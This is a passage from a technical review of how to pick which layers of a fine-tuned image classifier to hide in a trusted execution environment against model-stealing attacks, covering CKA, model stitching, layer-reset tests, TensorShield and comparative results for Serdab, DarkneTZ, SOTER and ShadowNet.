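The result also depends on the inputs. With strings of random characters, early and late layers still agreed across models but middle layers did not. The agreement often arose because the layers grouped strings that ended in the same few characters. On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B looked alike at every depth, but their late layers differed on prompts that gave instructions. A company that measures similarity on general text could therefore miss differences that matter for its own task. Fine-tuning can make these differences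 large. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) reports that CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers of small models after fine-tuning.

### Joining two networks together

Two layers can have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) similarity of 1 and still not be interchangeable, because CKA ignores the order of the features and the next layer depends on it. An attacker therefore can't simply put early layers from a separately trained network beneath the victim's exposed late layers.

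In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) put the first layers of one image network in front of the last layers of another, AlexNet. The combined network had an error above 99%, compared with 43% for AlexNet on its own. They then added a small linear layer at the join (a stitching layer) and trained it on ImageNet images, so that it could reorder and mix the features into the form that AlexNet's later layers had been trained on.

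| AlexNet layers replaced | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on places | Front trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Although the places network had learned to recognise scenes, its first layer was a perfect replacement. By the fifth layer, the difference in task mattered a great deal.

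If an attacker can build a stitched network that is d points less accurate than the victim, hiding the replaced layers reduces the attacker's accuracy by at most d points. For AlexNet, hiding the first layer would not reduce the accuracy of an attacker who could train the stitching layer this well. Hiding the first five layers would reduce it by at most 22 points if the attacker had only the places network, and by at most 7 points if the attacker had the other ImageNet network.

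Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, repeated the test with newer networks. In convolutional networks, their stitching layer mixed the feature maps at each position but could not combine neighbouring positions. In a vision transformer, it applied one linear map to every token. They trained pairs of networks, including several ResNets and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Stitching each pair raised the error by up to about 3 percentage points across all the depths they tested. On ImageNet, stitching networks trained without labels to one trained with labels raised the error by up to 5 points.

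Changing the labels affected mainly the later layers. The team trained some networks only to separate animals from objects, and others on images with some or all of the labels randomized, then stitched the front layers of each into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The first half of the layers worked about as well as the originals, except when all the labels were random. A company's unusual labels may therefore do little to make its early layers unique.

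As a control, Bansal's team also replaced a network's early layers with random, untrained ones. The network did badly when they replaced many layers, but replacing only the first few did little harm. Low error in that case is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same features. The result still weakens the case for hiding the first few layers, since an attacker may barely need a public model to replace them.

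A stitching layer between two sets of 64 feature maps needs only 4,096 weights, apart from normalisation, compared with 36,864 in a typical early layer of ResNet-18. Attackers can also merge it into a neighbouring layer, so it doesn't have to slow down the stolen model. But Bansal's team trained their stitching layers on the task's whole training set, so their results don't show how well one would work if the attacker had fewer than 500 queries, as Zhang and colleagues assume.

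An attacker replacing hidden early layers may be able to train the substitute to match their output, rather than relying on labels alone. The victim's first exposed layer needs input from the TEE, and the attacker can read that input unless the system masks it. Each unmasked query would reveal the hidden layers' whole output for that image. This is an inference from how partial shielding works; Lenc and Bansal did not study theft.

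Bansal's team also found that some layers need more data than others. They trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and stitched their fronts into a network trained on 10,000. When only the first few layers were replaced, the amount of data made little difference. When the replaced section reached the middle of the network, performance fell quickly as the data shrank. The team then trained layers near both ends on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full dataset, which lowered performance by only about 2 or 3 points. For this kind of network, an attacker short of data may have most trouble relearning the middle. But Zhang's attacker has fewer than 500 images, and the ends may also be hard to relearn with so few.

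### When the two tests disagree

CKA and stitching sometimes give quite different results. Bansal's team compared a ResNet-18 trained with labels to one trained without them. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3 points. Between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0, yet stitching the better network's layers into the weaker one improved it.

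CKA counts every feature, including those that later layers ignore. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer's output would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could discard those columns. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a layer is hard to replace. The 0.05 that Neyshabur and colleagues measured in the last block of their X-ray network shows a large change, but not that an attacker would struggle to find a substitute.

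Stitching has also drawn criticism as a measure of similarity. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers from quite different depths of small ResNets and still got high accuracy, as long as the layer supplying the features came from later in its network than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the stitching layer learns other features that happen to give the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that training a stitching layer only on the final task can produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally handles. It proposes training the layer to match the original activations directly.

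*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that two layers hold the same information about a task only if stitching works in both directions. Success in one direction could just mean that the first layer holds more information than the second.

Most of these objections don't matter to a thief, who needs a substitute to work in only one direction and can accept one that works for the wrong reasons. One objection does matter. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that could be stitched together even though they relied on different visual cues to solve the same task. A stolen model built this way might match the victim on ordinary test images but fail on unusual ones, where the cues conflict. If the victim's value lies in handling such images, average accuracy would overstate the theft's success.

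### How reliable CKA is

Davari and colleagues raised the best-known objection to CKA. They showed that moving the activations of some inputs can change the CKA score to almost any chosen value without changing what the network does. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises this objection.

For example, suppose a layer has one feature, with values (1, −1, 1, −1) for four inputs, and the network's answer depends only on the sign. Changing the last value to −11 leaves every answer the same, but CKA between the old and new versions is 196/396, or about 0.49. An owner measuring their own model has no reason to manipulate the score like this, but a few extreme inputs could have the same effect by accident, so it is worth checking whether removing them changes the score much.

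CKA can also miss real differences because it gives so much weight to the features that vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that the effect on CKA of changing a direction grows with the square of that direction's variance. Suppose two layers share a feature with variance 10, and each also has a feature with variance 1 that is unrelated to everything else. CKA is 100/101, or 0.99, although half of each layer's features have nothing in common with the other layer. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) describes the same weakness in trained networks, where CKA barely changes until the highest-variance directions are removed. If what a company taught its model lies in the lower-variance directions, a layer from a public model could score close to 1 and still lack it.

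Ordinary CKA can also mislead when there are far more features than inputs, because it approaches 1 even for unrelated random data. Each input then resembles itself strongly and the others hardly at all, so any two tables of similarities look alike. The usual correction, debiased CKA, removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to language models' activations, or shuffling them so that the inputs no longer matched, raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version.

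*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a different correction, comparing the score with scores for shuffled data, and got nearly the same result as debiased CKA. This agreement suggests that debiasing fixes most of the problem caused by wide layers. However, *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no fully unbiased estimator, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular corrected version can score perfectly aligned layers very low when researchers sample only some inputs and neurons. A company can avoid sampling neurons, which brain recordings require, because it can read every neuron in its own model.

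### Using similarity to choose layers

CKA takes little compute because it requires no training, so a company can compare its model with many public ones before simulating any attack. The comparison should use many inputs from the model's own task. It also helps to first train two copies of the company's network from different random seeds, if the budget allows, and compare them with each other. If a public layer is as similar to the company's layer as the second copy's is, the company has little reason to think its layer is unusual.

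A high score is a reason to try replacing that layer with the public one. The owner can train a stitching layer using as many queries as an attacker might have, then measure the resulting model's accuracy. If the accuracy is close to the original model's, hiding the layer isn't worth much secure memory. Poor accuracy means the layer may be worth hiding, but before relying on that result, the owner should also fine-tune the substitute as an attacker could and try other public models.

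Layers with low CKA scores also need a stitching test against public models, since they may differ only in ways that the rest of the network ignores. Neither method measures how quickly an attacker could relearn a layer from the victim model's answers.

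## Layer-resetting experiments and the difference between importance and specificity

A company could also look for valuable layers without comparing its network to anyone else's, by damaging one layer at a time and measuring how much worse the network gets. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran the best-known version of this test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They were studying why very large networks work well on new data, not theft. Their results seem to imply that a company should hide its early layers first, which is the opposite of what the transfer experiments suggest.

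### Resetting a trained layer

The team saved each network's weights before training began, then trained it as usual. For every layer in turn, they did the following:

1. Put back the random weights the layer had before training, and leave all the other layers as trained.
2. Test the network straight away, with no retraining.

In a harsher version, they replaced the layer's weights with fresh random ones drawn from the same distribution. They called a layer "ambient" ("robust" in the 2022 journal version) if a reset barely affected performance, and "critical" if it badly hurt performance. They set no fixed threshold but rarely needed one, because resetting a critical layer often reduced the network's accuracy to chance level.

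The simplest network tested had three hidden layers of 256 units and read handwritten digits. It was fully connected, so every unit took input from every unit in the layer before. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights ruined the network's accuracy, while resetting any one of the later layers did little harm. Giving any layer fresh random weights also ruined the accuracy. The trained layers had presumably adapted to weights close to their neighbours' initial ones, so different random weights didn't work.

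Resetting the later layers did less harm in wider networks. This trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder than handwritten digits. VGG networks, which are plain chains of convolutional layers, had more critical layers than the fully connected networks, but those critical layers were still near the input.

### Critical layers in ResNets

The critical layers in ResNets are spread throughout the network. A ResNet is divided into stages, and at each new stage the feature maps shrink to half the width and height while their number doubles. In most blocks, the residual connection passes the input on unchanged. The first block of a stage has to convert the input to the new shape, and these blocks tended to be critical. Within a stage, the pattern resembled that of a small VGG network.

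The table gives test errors for the other blocks, whose residual connection leaves the input unchanged. The last two columns are for new networks that the team trained with all of these blocks either frozen at their random weights or left out.

| Network | Intact | One block reset (average) | Blocks never trained | Blocks missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
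| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

Resetting one block of ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The average drop for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.36, so a few blocks there mattered much more than the rest.

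Layers that are ambient individually are generally not ambient together. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, resetting any single layer after the first did little harm, but resetting all of them at once did serious damage. Resetting every other layer did much less damage, and by choosing carefully, the team could reset up to about half the layers together.

The columns on the right show how much retraining can repair. Resetting all those blocks at once in a finished deep ResNet did far more harm than training a network around them from the start. An attacker would also retrain, so a reset test overstates what the attacker would lose. However, the networks in the table were trained on the whole training set, which an attacker may not have.

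### Distance travelled in training is a poor guide

An owner cannot reliably find the critical layers by subtracting initial weights from final ones and choosing the layers that moved furthest. Zhang, Bengio and Singer measured the distance between each layer's initial and final weights, both overall and as the largest change in any single weight. In the fully connected networks, this distance had no obvious connection with whether a layer was critical. In a VGG network, the overall distance did seem to track criticality but the largest change did not, and in ResNet-50 the link was weak.

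Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, got a similar result for ResNet-18, using finer resets of individual convolutions instead of whole blocks. Neither the distance moved nor the spectrum of the weight matrix (how strongly it stretches its input in different directions) separated critical parts from the others. They proposed measuring how far back towards its starting weights a layer can go before the network fails:

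criticality = smallest value of α² × ‖final − initial‖² / σ²

Here α is 1 at the final weights and 0 at the initial ones, and σ is the size of the random noise added to the weights at that point. The minimum covers only combinations of α and σ that keep the training error below a chosen limit. A layer whose weights moved far during training can still score close to zero if the error also stays below that limit with α near zero, because the movement made no difference to the network's answers.

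A layer's distance from the public base model has the same weakness as a guide to shielding. Fine-tuning may change the layer's weights a lot without changing what the network does, or change them slightly in a way that matters.

### How far the pattern holds

Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained most of their networks without two standard techniques, weight decay and batch normalisation, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by nearly 10 points. They repeated the resets on networks trained with both techniques, and the differences between layers were still clear.

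The training method matters more than that check suggests. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024), Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues gave random weights to single layers of fifty ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and measured how much the class probabilities changed. The first convolution and the classifier were critical in every model, and no layer was dispensable in all of them. One convolution in the third stage scored 36% on this measure on average, but 95% in a model trained with a particular kind of image mixing. Results for a few layers also varied a lot with the random weights used, so the team averaged three trials. A company therefore can't assume that a published chart of critical layers for its architecture will match its own network.

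Transformers show a similar sensitivity near the input. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that randomizing the weights of one feed-forward layer at a time did by far the most damage in the first block, in both a vision transformer and GPT-2. Deeper layers can also be sensitive. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that removing a layer about a third of the way through a small language model did the most harm.

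### Early layers can be critical and public

Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two layers could come from a network trained on other classes with almost no loss of accuracy. In many of the networks that Zhang, Bengio and Singer tested, resetting the first layers did the most damage. These results can both be true because a reset replaces a layer with random weights, while a transfer replaces it with one already trained to detect edges and colours. The network needs a good edge detector, but one from another network works almost as well, and an attacker can download one.

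The transfer experiment also retrained the later layers, which might account for some of the difference. A reset test on a fine-tuned network avoids this problem because it requires no retraining. The network started from public weights, so resetting a layer to its initial weights replaces it with the public layer. The test therefore measures how well the public layer can replace the victim's, whereas in a network trained from scratch it measures the layer's importance.

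Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, ran the layer-resetting test on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They fine-tuned all four from ImageNet on five medical datasets, ranging from 3,662 retinal photographs to 327,680 tissue patches. Few layers were critical. In ResNet-50, the critical layers were the final ones and some of those where the feature maps change size. Resetting layers did little harm anywhere in the transformers, although their earliest layers changed more during fine-tuning on larger datasets.

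The small transformer, DeiT-S, is a clear case of layers that are both important and public. On the retinal photographs, it scored 0.894 on a measure of agreement with the correct grades when it started from ImageNet weights, and 0.721 when it started from random numbers with the same mean and variance in each layer. Across the datasets, most of the gain from ImageNet weights came from the early layers, which apparently take more images to train than a medical dataset provides. Yet resetting those layers to their ImageNet weights after fine-tuning did little harm. Hiding them would protect the part of a clinic's model that would be hardest to learn from the clinic's own data, but a thief could use the public ImageNet versions instead.

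Chest X-rays are a partial exception. Neyshabur and colleagues found that layers became more critical towards the output and that the classifier was critical after fine-tuning, as expected with new labels. But they also listed the first convolution as critical, even though, by CKA, it had stayed more similar to its public version than any later layer had. A small change at the input affects every later layer, so even a first layer that closely resembles its public version needs testing.

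An owner can test a layer in minutes by replacing its weights with the public ones. If the network still works, hiding that layer alone isn't worthwhile. If the network fails, an attacker may still be able to retrain the layer, as with a new classifier. The owner should also replace several layers together, since layers that are ambient individually can be critical as a group.

A ranking by importance alone would often put early layers at the top, because it lacks any comparison with what the attacker already has.

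### TensorShield's score

Sun and colleagues built that comparison into TensorShield's criticality score. Written out in full for one tensor (usually one convolution, so a block of a ResNet contains several), it is:

score = [(1/n) × Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) × Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(V, P)]

The first bracket is the tensor's importance. L is the training error, n is the number of weights in the tensor, and wᵢ is one of them. The slope ∂L/∂wᵢ is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, and Δwᵢ is the weight's latest update. Their product estimates how much the update changed the error, and a reduction is positive in the score. For example, if the slope is 0.2 and the weight decreases by 0.05, the error falls by about 0.01. The bracket averages these reductions over the n weights.

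Apart from the division by n, this is essentially the importance score of ElasticTrainer, a system for faster training on small devices.

The paper calls the second bracket "attention transition". In it, V is the victim model's Grad-CAM heat map at that tensor, and P is the public model's.

Take two tensors from an invented classifier that a company fine-tuned from a public model:

| Tensor | Importance per weight | Cosine with public map | Score |
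|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 0.98 | 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 |
| Later convolution | 2 | 0.40 | 2 × 0.60 = 1.20 |

The first convolution is four times as important as the other layer, but its score is less than a seventh as high. For the scores to be equal, the first convolution's cosine would have to fall to 0.85, which might happen if the company had adapted the model to an unusual camera.

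Something similar happened in a real ResNet-18 that the team had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The heat map for its first convolution highlighted much the same regions as the public model's, so that layer's score dropped. For a convolution at the start of the third stage, the highlighted regions were quite different, and the layer kept its high rank. The heat maps also differed at the start of the first stage, which is very early in the network, so the score doesn't simply reproduce the rule that late layers are specific.

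The heat maps only indirectly measure what an attacker could replace. Two networks might use the same part of a picture, such as a dog's head, but classify it differently. The cosine similarity between their heat maps would be near 1 even if the public layer's features didn't distinguish the victim's breeds. A heat map at one layer also depends on the layers before and after it, so it may differ because of changes elsewhere. Swapping in the public weights and measuring the accuracy would avoid both problems, but it has the retraining difficulty described above.

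### Choosing how many tensors to hide

The score only ranks the tensors, and the simulated attack determines how many to hide (k). Running that attack to the end for every possible k would take a long time.

Sun's team attacked a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they could predict the outcome from the surrogate's error in the first few training passes. When they hid only the top three or five tensors, the surrogate started with a much lower error than when they hid everything, because the exposed layers gave it a head start. When they hid nine or ten, its error started and fell almost exactly as it did under full shielding.

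TensorShield uses this as follows:

1. Run the attack with nothing hidden and with everything hidden, and record how the error falls.
2. Hide the top k tensors and run only the first passes, for example 20.
3. Compare the starting error and its rate of fall with the fully shielded case.
4. Once they match, hide a smaller share of each chosen layer and repeat, stopping at the smallest amount that still matches.

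On average, this took 10.9 passes instead of 100. In their survey of mobile AI security, Huang and colleagues still count it as part of the system's overhead, along with the 23 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes needed to measure each device's speed.

The simulated attack also limits the damage from a poor ranking. If the company keeps adding tensors until the attack fails, it can reach its security target even with an importance score, but it will hide more of the model than it needs to. Sun's team found that ranking tensors with ElasticTrainer met the same target as TensorShield, but TensorShield needed to hide 70.32% fewer weights on average, or 17.62 percentage points less of the model. In the ResNet-18 case, TensorShield dropped five tensors that ElasticTrainer had chosen, three because the public model's versions were as good and two because they were so large. With a fixed memory budget,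 a poor ranking would leave valuable tensors exposed.

*TT-SEAL* (2026), a later scheme for compressed networks, similarly combines a ranking with an attack. It measures importance from gradients, then looks for the set of components that can be encrypted with the least overhead while keeping a substitute model within 3 points of the fully encrypted baseline.

### Gains over shielding early or late layers

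Sun's team compared TensorShield with Serdab, which hides early layers, and DarkneTZ, which hides late ones, on four convolutional networks and four image datasets. TensorShield reduced stealing accuracy by 28.54% on average, and by 45.97% at most, compared with the two fixed rules. Stealing accuracy with TensorShield was 1.03 times that with full shielding.

The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 provides the most useful comparison for choosing layers. DarkneTZ hid four late layers containing over 85% of the weights, and the attack still succeeded. Late convolutions have many more weights than early ones, so hiding a large share of a model's weights can still leave most of its layers exposed. TensorShield hid about 8% of the weights, in tensors scattered from early to late layers, and came close to full protection. Serdab hid four early layers and also did worse than TensorShield.

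No fixed depth worked well everywhere. When the team hid progressively more late layers of ResNet-18, stealing accuracy fell similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but quite differently on STL-10, another photo dataset. TensorShield saved the most memory, relative to the importance scores, on datasets with few classes. The team attributes this to the public models already providing more of what those simpler tasks need.

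### Limits of the evidence for TensorShield

All the tests used convolutional networks on standard photographs. Sun's team cite a survey in which such networks made up 87.7% of the models in Android apps that use deep learning, and they leave language models to future work. Extending the method to them would require replacing the heat maps, because text has no image regions to compare.

A larger concern is that Sun's team used the same attack, Knockoff Nets, both to choose the tensors and to judge the result. This is a standard method, which they took from the benchmark suite ML-Doctor. A defence that stops adding tensors once this attack fails will naturally do well against it. The team also kept the usual query limit of 1% of the training examples. An independent test would fix the selection of tensors first and then let other people attack it.

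The simulation also assumes that the attacker starts from the public model the company expects. If a public model closer to the company's task appears after the devices ship, the company can't make the exposed tensors secret again, even if the newer model makes them more useful to the attacker.

Each new victim model needs its own scores and simulated attacks, because the importance term, the heat maps and the attack all depend on how the company trained the model. The importance term is based on the updates in one pass of training. Updates usually shrink as training ends, so the ranking could depend on when the company measures them. A company that releases a new version every month would have to repeat the selection each time, and the new selection could expose a tensor that was hidden in the old version. If that tensor had barely changed between versions, the new release would also reveal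 part of the older model.

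## What attackers recovered when early, middle or late layers were shielded

The fixed rules of Serdab and DarkneTZ, which TensorShield beat, had already done badly in a wider test by Zhang and colleagues, published in 2023 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They reviewed earlier systems that split a network between a TEE and an unprotected GPU, sorted ten of them into five groups by what they hide, and attacked one system from each group.

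Three of the five systems hide whole layers. Serdab hides the first four. DarkneTZ hides only the last layer, the classifier, in the version tested here, though Sun and colleagues later set it to hide four late layers. SOTER hides a random 20% of the layers and disguises the others by multiplying their weights by a number. The fourth system hides the 1% of weights with the largest magnitudes, and the fifth, ShadowNet, leaves every convolution outside the TEE in scrambled form.

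### The victims and the attack

The team fine-tuned public AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16 models on each of four image datasets, producing 12 victim models. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and UTKFace (face photographs that the team sorted into four racial categories). An appendix adds two larger networks, ResNet-34 and VGG19.

The query limit was usually 1% of the training set, which is fewer than 500 images for either CIFAR dataset and fewer than 198 for UTKFace. The label-only attacker started from the same public model as the others but had no exposed layers to copy, so any difference between its results and theirs comes from the exposed weights.

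For each victim, the team divided the stealing accuracy by the label-only accuracy, then averaged the 12 ratios. The table shows these averages alongside the plain average of the stealing accuracies.

| What the TEE hides | Stealing accuracy relative to label-only | Average stealing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 times | 84.2% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 times | 78.8% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 times | 78.3% |
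| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 times | 73.1% |
| Everything (label-only) | 1.00 times | 24.3% |

The ratios come from the paper's table; the first is given as 4.24 or 4.26 in the text. They are hard to compare across datasets. On UTKFace, the label-only copy was right at least 45% of the time, so even a perfect copy would have a ratio of only about 2.2. In percentage points, which are clearer, hiding everything gave 60 points of protection on average, compared with 5 for the first four layers, 6 for the last layer and 11 for the random 20%.

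SOTER's lead depends on two victim models, AlexNet on STL-10 and AlexNet on UTKFace, which account for more than half of its total protection. Across the other ten, SOTER gave 6.2 points of protection, slightly less than the 6.7 from hiding the last layer alone.

The label-only baseline may also be too low. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, an attacker with a pretrained network and nearly 500 labelled images reached only 15% to 24%. A better training method would probably raise that, making full shielding look less valuable. It wouldn't make the partial schemes look better, though, because the attacker could use the same method against them.

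### VGG16 on CIFAR-100

One victim shows the usual pattern clearly.

| What the TEE hides | Stealing accuracy | Protection bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.78% | 0 points |
| First four layers | 72.19% | 0.59 points |
| Random 20% of layers | 66.06% | 6.72 points |
| Last layer | 63.68% | 9.10 points |
| Everything | 10.93% | 61.85 points |

Hiding the first four layers gave about 1% of the protection of full shielding, and hiding the last layer gave about 15%. VGG16's first four convolutions do about 31% of its arithmetic, and the team estimates that a TEE is about 30 times slower than a GPU. Shielding those four layers would therefore make the model roughly ten times slower for a little over half a point of protection.

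The public model fills the early gap well for reasons that follow from how the company built its model:

1. The company starts from a public VGG16. Its first layers are general, so fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 has little reason to change them much.
2. The attacker fills the gap with the public VGG16's first four layers. The hidden layers began as these same layers, so the filters are in the same order and the victim's fifth layer receives each feature map in its usual place.
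3. Every layer from the fifth to the classifier is an exact copy, and the classifier already has the victim's 100 categories. The surrogate probably works fairly well before any training.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate on the victim's answers. Fewer than 500 are enough, because training only has to correct for the small differences between the public early layers and the hidden ones.

ShadowNet adds random masks to the filters in each exposed layer and shuffles their order. After removing the masks, the attackers matched each filter to the closest one in the same layer of the public model and gave it that filter's position. This put more than 95% of the filters back in their correct places. Nearly every fine-tuned filter was therefore still closer to the public filter it came from than to any other in that layer.

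When the last layer is hidden, the attacker can't replace it with a public one, because no public classifier has been fitted to the company's categories. The attacker has to learn 100 categories from fewer than five examples each, yet the copy reached 63.68%. The label-only attacker also had to learn a classifier from the same number of answers, but reached only 10.93%. The difference of almost 53 points comes from the exposed layers beneath the classifier. Fine-tuning had adapted them to separate the company's categories, so the attacker needed only a few examples to label each one. Since public layers could easily replace the first four, most of the gain probably came from the convolutions between those four and the classifier.

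A copy can also be judged by its fidelity, the share of test images on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. For this VGG16, fidelity was 88.96% with the first four layers hidden and 73.45% with the last layer hidden, so hiding the classifier did make the copy less faithful.

When DarkneTZ hid only the last layer, it gave almost no protection against an attacker who wants to fool the victim model instead of replacing it. In the tests, the attacker used each copy of the victim to make adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, and then showed them to the victim. At least 95% of the images fooled the victim in every case, compared with 4% to 27% of images made with a label-only copy.

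### More classes make the last layer worth more

The result for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 doesn't hold for every victim. Hiding the last layer protected seven of the 12 main victims better than hiding the first four layers did, and the reverse was true for the other five. With the two larger networks included, hiding early layers worked better for 11 victims and worse for nine.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, averaged results across all 20 victims, and the order of the schemes changed. Stealing accuracy was 4.57 times the label-only baseline with no shielding, 4.27 with the last layer hidden, 4.20 with a random 20% hidden and 4.10 with the first four layers hidden.

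One victim model, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accounts for the change in order between early and late layers. Its stealing accuracy was 30.88% with the first four layers hidden and 86.28% with the last layer hidden. Without it, the averages are 4.18 for the first four layers and 4.12 for the last, so hiding the last layer again protects slightly better.

The attacker's score of 30.88% on ResNet-34 with its early layers shielded looks more like a failed training run than evidence that those layers are unusually private. The same attack on ResNet-18 reached 93.94%. Hiding just 1% of ResNet-34's weights, chosen by magnitude, apparently cut the attacker's score to 14.31%, but hiding a random 20% of its layers left the score at 93.10%. An attacker whose copy scored 30.88% would change the training settings and try again.

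The number of classes predicts which layer is best to hide more reliably than the choice of network does. On CIFAR-100, hiding the last layer gave better protection for all five networks. The table shows the average protection gained on each dataset, excluding the odd ResNet-34 result.

| Dataset | Classes | First four layers hidden | Last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.2 points | 9.9 points |
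| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7.4 points | 5.6 points |
| STL-10 | 10 | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| UTKFace | 4 | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |

A likely reason is that the attacker gets fewer answers per class when there are more classes. The query limit allows just under five answers per class on CIFAR-100, but just under 50 on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace. A classifier with four or ten classes is easy to relearn from nearly 50 answers per class, so hiding it achieves little.

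The protection gained by hiding a classifier with many classes therefore depends on the query limit. The team tested attackers with up to 30,000 queries, but only against their own system and the label-only baseline. Relearning the last layers was easy in Yosinski's same-task control, which had plenty of data, so an attacker with unlimited queries might reduce the 9.9 points on CIFAR-100 to very little.

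Accuracy differences of one or two percentage points between schemes mean little, because the copy of ResNet-34 that scored 93.10% was two points more accurate than the victim model.

### Why AlexNet looks different

AlexNet on CIFAR-10 is a more convincing exception. Its stealing accuracy was 83.72% with nothing hidden. Hiding the last layer reduced this to 77.15%, a drop of less than 7 points, while hiding the first four layers reduced it to 63.58%, a drop of about 20 points.

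The most obvious explanation is that the first four layers make up a different share of each network. If the team counted convolutions, as they did when they later varied the amount of shielding, Serdab hid four of VGG16's 13 convolutions but four of AlexNet's five, and those four do about 84% of AlexNet's arithmetic. The AlexNet attacker would then have had to replace most of the network, with only one convolution and the classifier left to compensate for any mismatch. Even so, the attacker's copy was 39 points more accurate than the label-only copy.

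The type of image may also have mattered. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 pixels wide, much smaller than typical photographs, and Lee's fine-tuning experiments showed that early layers can be the ones that need to adapt when the kind of input changes. But the type of image can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images, and there hiding the last layer protected AlexNet better, by 15 points to 10.

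Separating these causes would have required hiding equal amounts at each end of the network. The main comparison is between hiding one classifier and hiding four convolutions, so it can't show which depth gives more protection when the same amount is hidden.

### How much late shielding is enough

A second experiment comes closer to an equal comparison. The team started at the output and hid one more layer or block at a time, then did the same from the input. For each victim, they looked for the cheapest configuration C that satisfied

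|A(C) − A(everything shielded)| < Δ

where A is stealing accuracy and Δ is the difference the company will tolerate. They measured cost as the share of the network's arithmetic that runs inside the TEE.

| Victim | Hiding from the output end | Hiding from the input end |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
| AlexNet, STL-10 and UTKFace | 39.44% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 | 100% | 100% |
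| ResNet-18, UTKFace | 37.46% | 38.55% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, UTKFace | 69.23% | 100% |
| Average of the 12 victims | 82.13% | 94.88% |

For eight of the 12 victim models, shielding layers from the output end backward worked only when it covered the whole network, because leaving even one early section exposed gave the attacker a better copy than queries alone.

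For AlexNet on STL-10 and UTKFace, the better end to shield depended on how much was hidden. In the main comparison, hiding the first four layers protected the model better than hiding only the final classifier layer, which did little. But shielding from the output end matched full shielding once it covered 39.44% of the arithmetic, while shielding from the input end had to cover the whole model. On CIFAR-10, where AlexNet's early layers looked most valuable, partial shielding from either end did not match full shielding.

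The two larger networks fit the same pattern. Of all 20 victims, 12 needed full shielding whether it started at the input or the output. For seven of the other eight, starting at the output required less arithmetic in the TEE. The exception was ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, which had the suspicious 30.88% result.

These figures are for arithmetic. A comparison of memory use would favour late layers less. Running 39.44% of the arithmetic in a TEE 30 times slower than the GPU would make the model about 12 times slower, before counting the time to move data in and out.

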